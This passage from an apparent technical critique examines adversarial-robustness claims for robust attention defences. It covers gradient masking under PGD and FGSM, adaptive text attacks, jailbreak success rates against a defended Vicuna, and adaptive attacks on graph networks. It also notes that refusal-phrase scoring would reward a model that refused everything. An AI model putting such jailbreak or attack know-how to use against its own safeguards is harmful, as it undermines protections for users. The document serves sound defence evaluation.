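At the smaller budget, PGD is far stronger than FGSM against the ordinary model, but its advantage almost disappears at three rounds, and from four rounds on it is slightly weaker. This is the first warning sign, because robustness could explain a small difference between the two attacks but not why PGD, with its seven steps, does worse. The sign doesn't appear with Huber's loss, whose weights never reach zero. With three rounds and $\delta = 9$, accuracy is 61.38% under FGSM and 34.98% under PGD, much as in the ordinary model.

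Poor tuning is another possible explanation. Hou and colleagues used a PGD step of 0.00784, or 2/255, which is twice the smaller budget. Every step therefore pushes each pixel to one end of its allowed range, so PGD can't make finer adjustments. Steps of that size are good enough against the ordinary model but may be too coarse for the reweighted one. At a budget of 4/255, twice the step size, PGD is again clearly stronger than FGSM.

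Both explanations fit the tables, and they overlap, since masked gradients make an attack more sensitive to its step size. Either way, the 77.39% would overstate the model's robustness. The FGSM figure is no more reliable, because FGSM relies on the same gradients.

A stronger attack on the six-round model would settle the question. It should use a step size well below the budget, several random starts and many more than seven steps (Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000). It should also apply their method for unhelpful gradients, which runs the real layer forwards but computes the gradient as if a smoother function had replaced it.

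The Welsch weight would be a natural substitute for MCP here, because it shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. In the five-value example, its gradient would lead the search back from 7 towards the harmful values, whereas the gradient of ordinary attention would push the value further out.

The experiment should also include a query-based attack and adversarial images computed on the one-round version, since PGD defeats that version easily. An image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, and the ordinary model should be tested with the same attacks. If accuracy stayed near 77%, the defence would be sound at this budget. If it fell most of the way to the ordinary model's level, the published gain would mostly be due to a weak search for adversarial images.

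The results for reweighted keys look better on this test. In Han and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, PGD lowers the accuracy of RKDE attention more than FGSM or SPSA does. If they computed the attacks on the defended model, this is the expected order, and the first two warning signs are absent. The gains are also much smaller, so they need less explanation.

### Text attacks query the defended model

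Gradient masking is a much less likely explanation for the results on text, because TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug don't need gradients. They alter words and measure how the defended classifier's output changes, so each attack adapts to the defence to some extent.

Hou and colleagues report that on AG News, TextFooler makes 335 queries per article against BERT and 377 against BERT with ProAttention. Adding ProAttention to ALBERT raises the number from 316 to 418. Part of the increase probably comes from failed attacks, which continue through the text after a successful one would have stopped.

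However, these attacks are not designed around the reweighting. An adaptive version could search for synonyms whose values stay inside the threshold. It could also target words that receive most of the attention, since ProAttention can then move the output towards the corrupted value. Either change might need more queries, but a few hundred queries is a small number for testing a defence.

### Jailbreaks against Vicuna

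A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chatbot comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Hou and colleagues tested ProAttention with Huber's loss in Vicuna, first against jailbreaks computed on the unmodified model and then against jailbreaks computed on the defended one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeed. The last column shows the largest number of attack queries they tried.

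| Threshold $\delta$ | Transferred from ordinary Vicuna | Computed on the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | not reported |
| 0.3 | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 82.4% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the defence stops most of the transferred jailbreaks but few of those aimed at it. The strictest threshold, which gives the 1.8% figure, has not been tested directly.

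Transferred jailbreaks also seem fragile. SmoothLLM, another defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. It reduces the success rate on ordinary Vicuna to 0.9% when it swaps 5% of the characters. A prompt tuned closely to one model may stop working after almost any change, so its failure is weak evidence that the changed model is robust.

The reported average improvement of 10.4 percentage points under direct attack uses the best threshold for each number of queries. With a single threshold throughout, the average improvement is 6.0 points at 0.3, 6.6 at 0.5 and 9.7 at 0.7. The success rates suggest that the test used only about 100 requests, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

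The scoring counts an attack as failed if the reply contains any of ten stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an", and as successful otherwise. Nonsense without any of these phrases therefore counts as a successful jailbreak, and a reply that apologises and then complies counts as a refusal. A chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

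This makes it important to know whether Vicuna stays useful at the strictest threshold, but Hou and colleagues do not report its ordinary helpfulness at any threshold. It may become less useful at $\delta = 0.1$, because most values probably lie beyond that threshold. Huber's loss then acts almost like absolute loss, which reduced accuracy too much in LLaMA. Researchers could test this by measuring how often the defended Vicuna refuses harmless questions and how well it answers them.

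### Direct attacks on graphs

The most favourable results under direct attack come from experiments on graphs. In a citation network, each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. A graph network predicts a paper's topic by repeatedly averaging the paper's features with those of its neighbours, and an attacker adds or removes edges to corrupt the average. Hou and colleagues put ProAttention with MCP into GAT, a graph network that uses attention, and attacked the defended model with a version of PGD.

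They omit a useful baseline, a network that ignores the edges and classifies each paper by its own features. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, includes it. The two studies give identical scores for several other models, so the results should be comparable. The table shows accuracy in percent by the share of edges the attacker may change.

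| Dataset and model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GAT | 83.5 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| Cora-ML, GAT with ProAttention | 84.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| Cora-ML, no edges | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 73.4 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| Citeseer, GAT with ProAttention | 73.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
| Citeseer, no edges | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

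At the largest budget, ProAttention raises accuracy by nearly 10 points on Cora-ML and more than 16 on Citeseer, without reducing it on the clean graphs. On Cora-ML the defended network is more accurate than the one without edges at every budget, though by only 1.5 points at 40%. On Citeseer it is less accurate than the one without edges when the attacker may change 10% or more of the edges, so discarding the graph would be better at those budgets.

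Hou, Feng and colleagues also examined which edges the attacker chooses. Their own defence, RUNG, applies MCP to the difference between two connected nodes. The attacker responds by choosing edges between nodes with similar features, and these edges do less damage. This is the same strategy as choosing 2.25 instead of 10.

RUNG holds up well when the attacker targets individual nodes. On Cora-ML, when the attacker can change up to twice as many edges as a node already has, RUNG still classifies 69.3% of the targets correctly, compared with 14.0% for the same network with absolute loss and 72.6% for a network that doesn't use edges. If the attacker only adds edges, two thirds of the node's neighbours are then ones the attacker added, which should break an estimator that relies on neighbours alone. But RUNG compares each neighbour with the node itself and keeps pulling the node towards its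 original features, a fixed reference point that this attacker can't change and that ProAttention lacks.

Past results on graph defences are a reason for caution about all these figures. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for seven well-known defences. Robustness was on average 40% lower than under the usual transferred attacks, measured by the area under the accuracy curve. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. The simplest took about half an hour to break, and another took three days.

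One of the seven, Soft-Median, is closely related to robust attention and gives neighbours less weight the further they lie from the median. It was among the better defences, but its advantage was smaller than its designers had reported, even though they had already run gradient attacks directly on it. Part of the attack's improvement came from switching off the defence's hard filter while computing gradients, then testing the altered graph on the complete defence. MCP's threshold is also a hard filter, so a natural next step would be to test the gains on Cora-ML and Citeseer in the same way.
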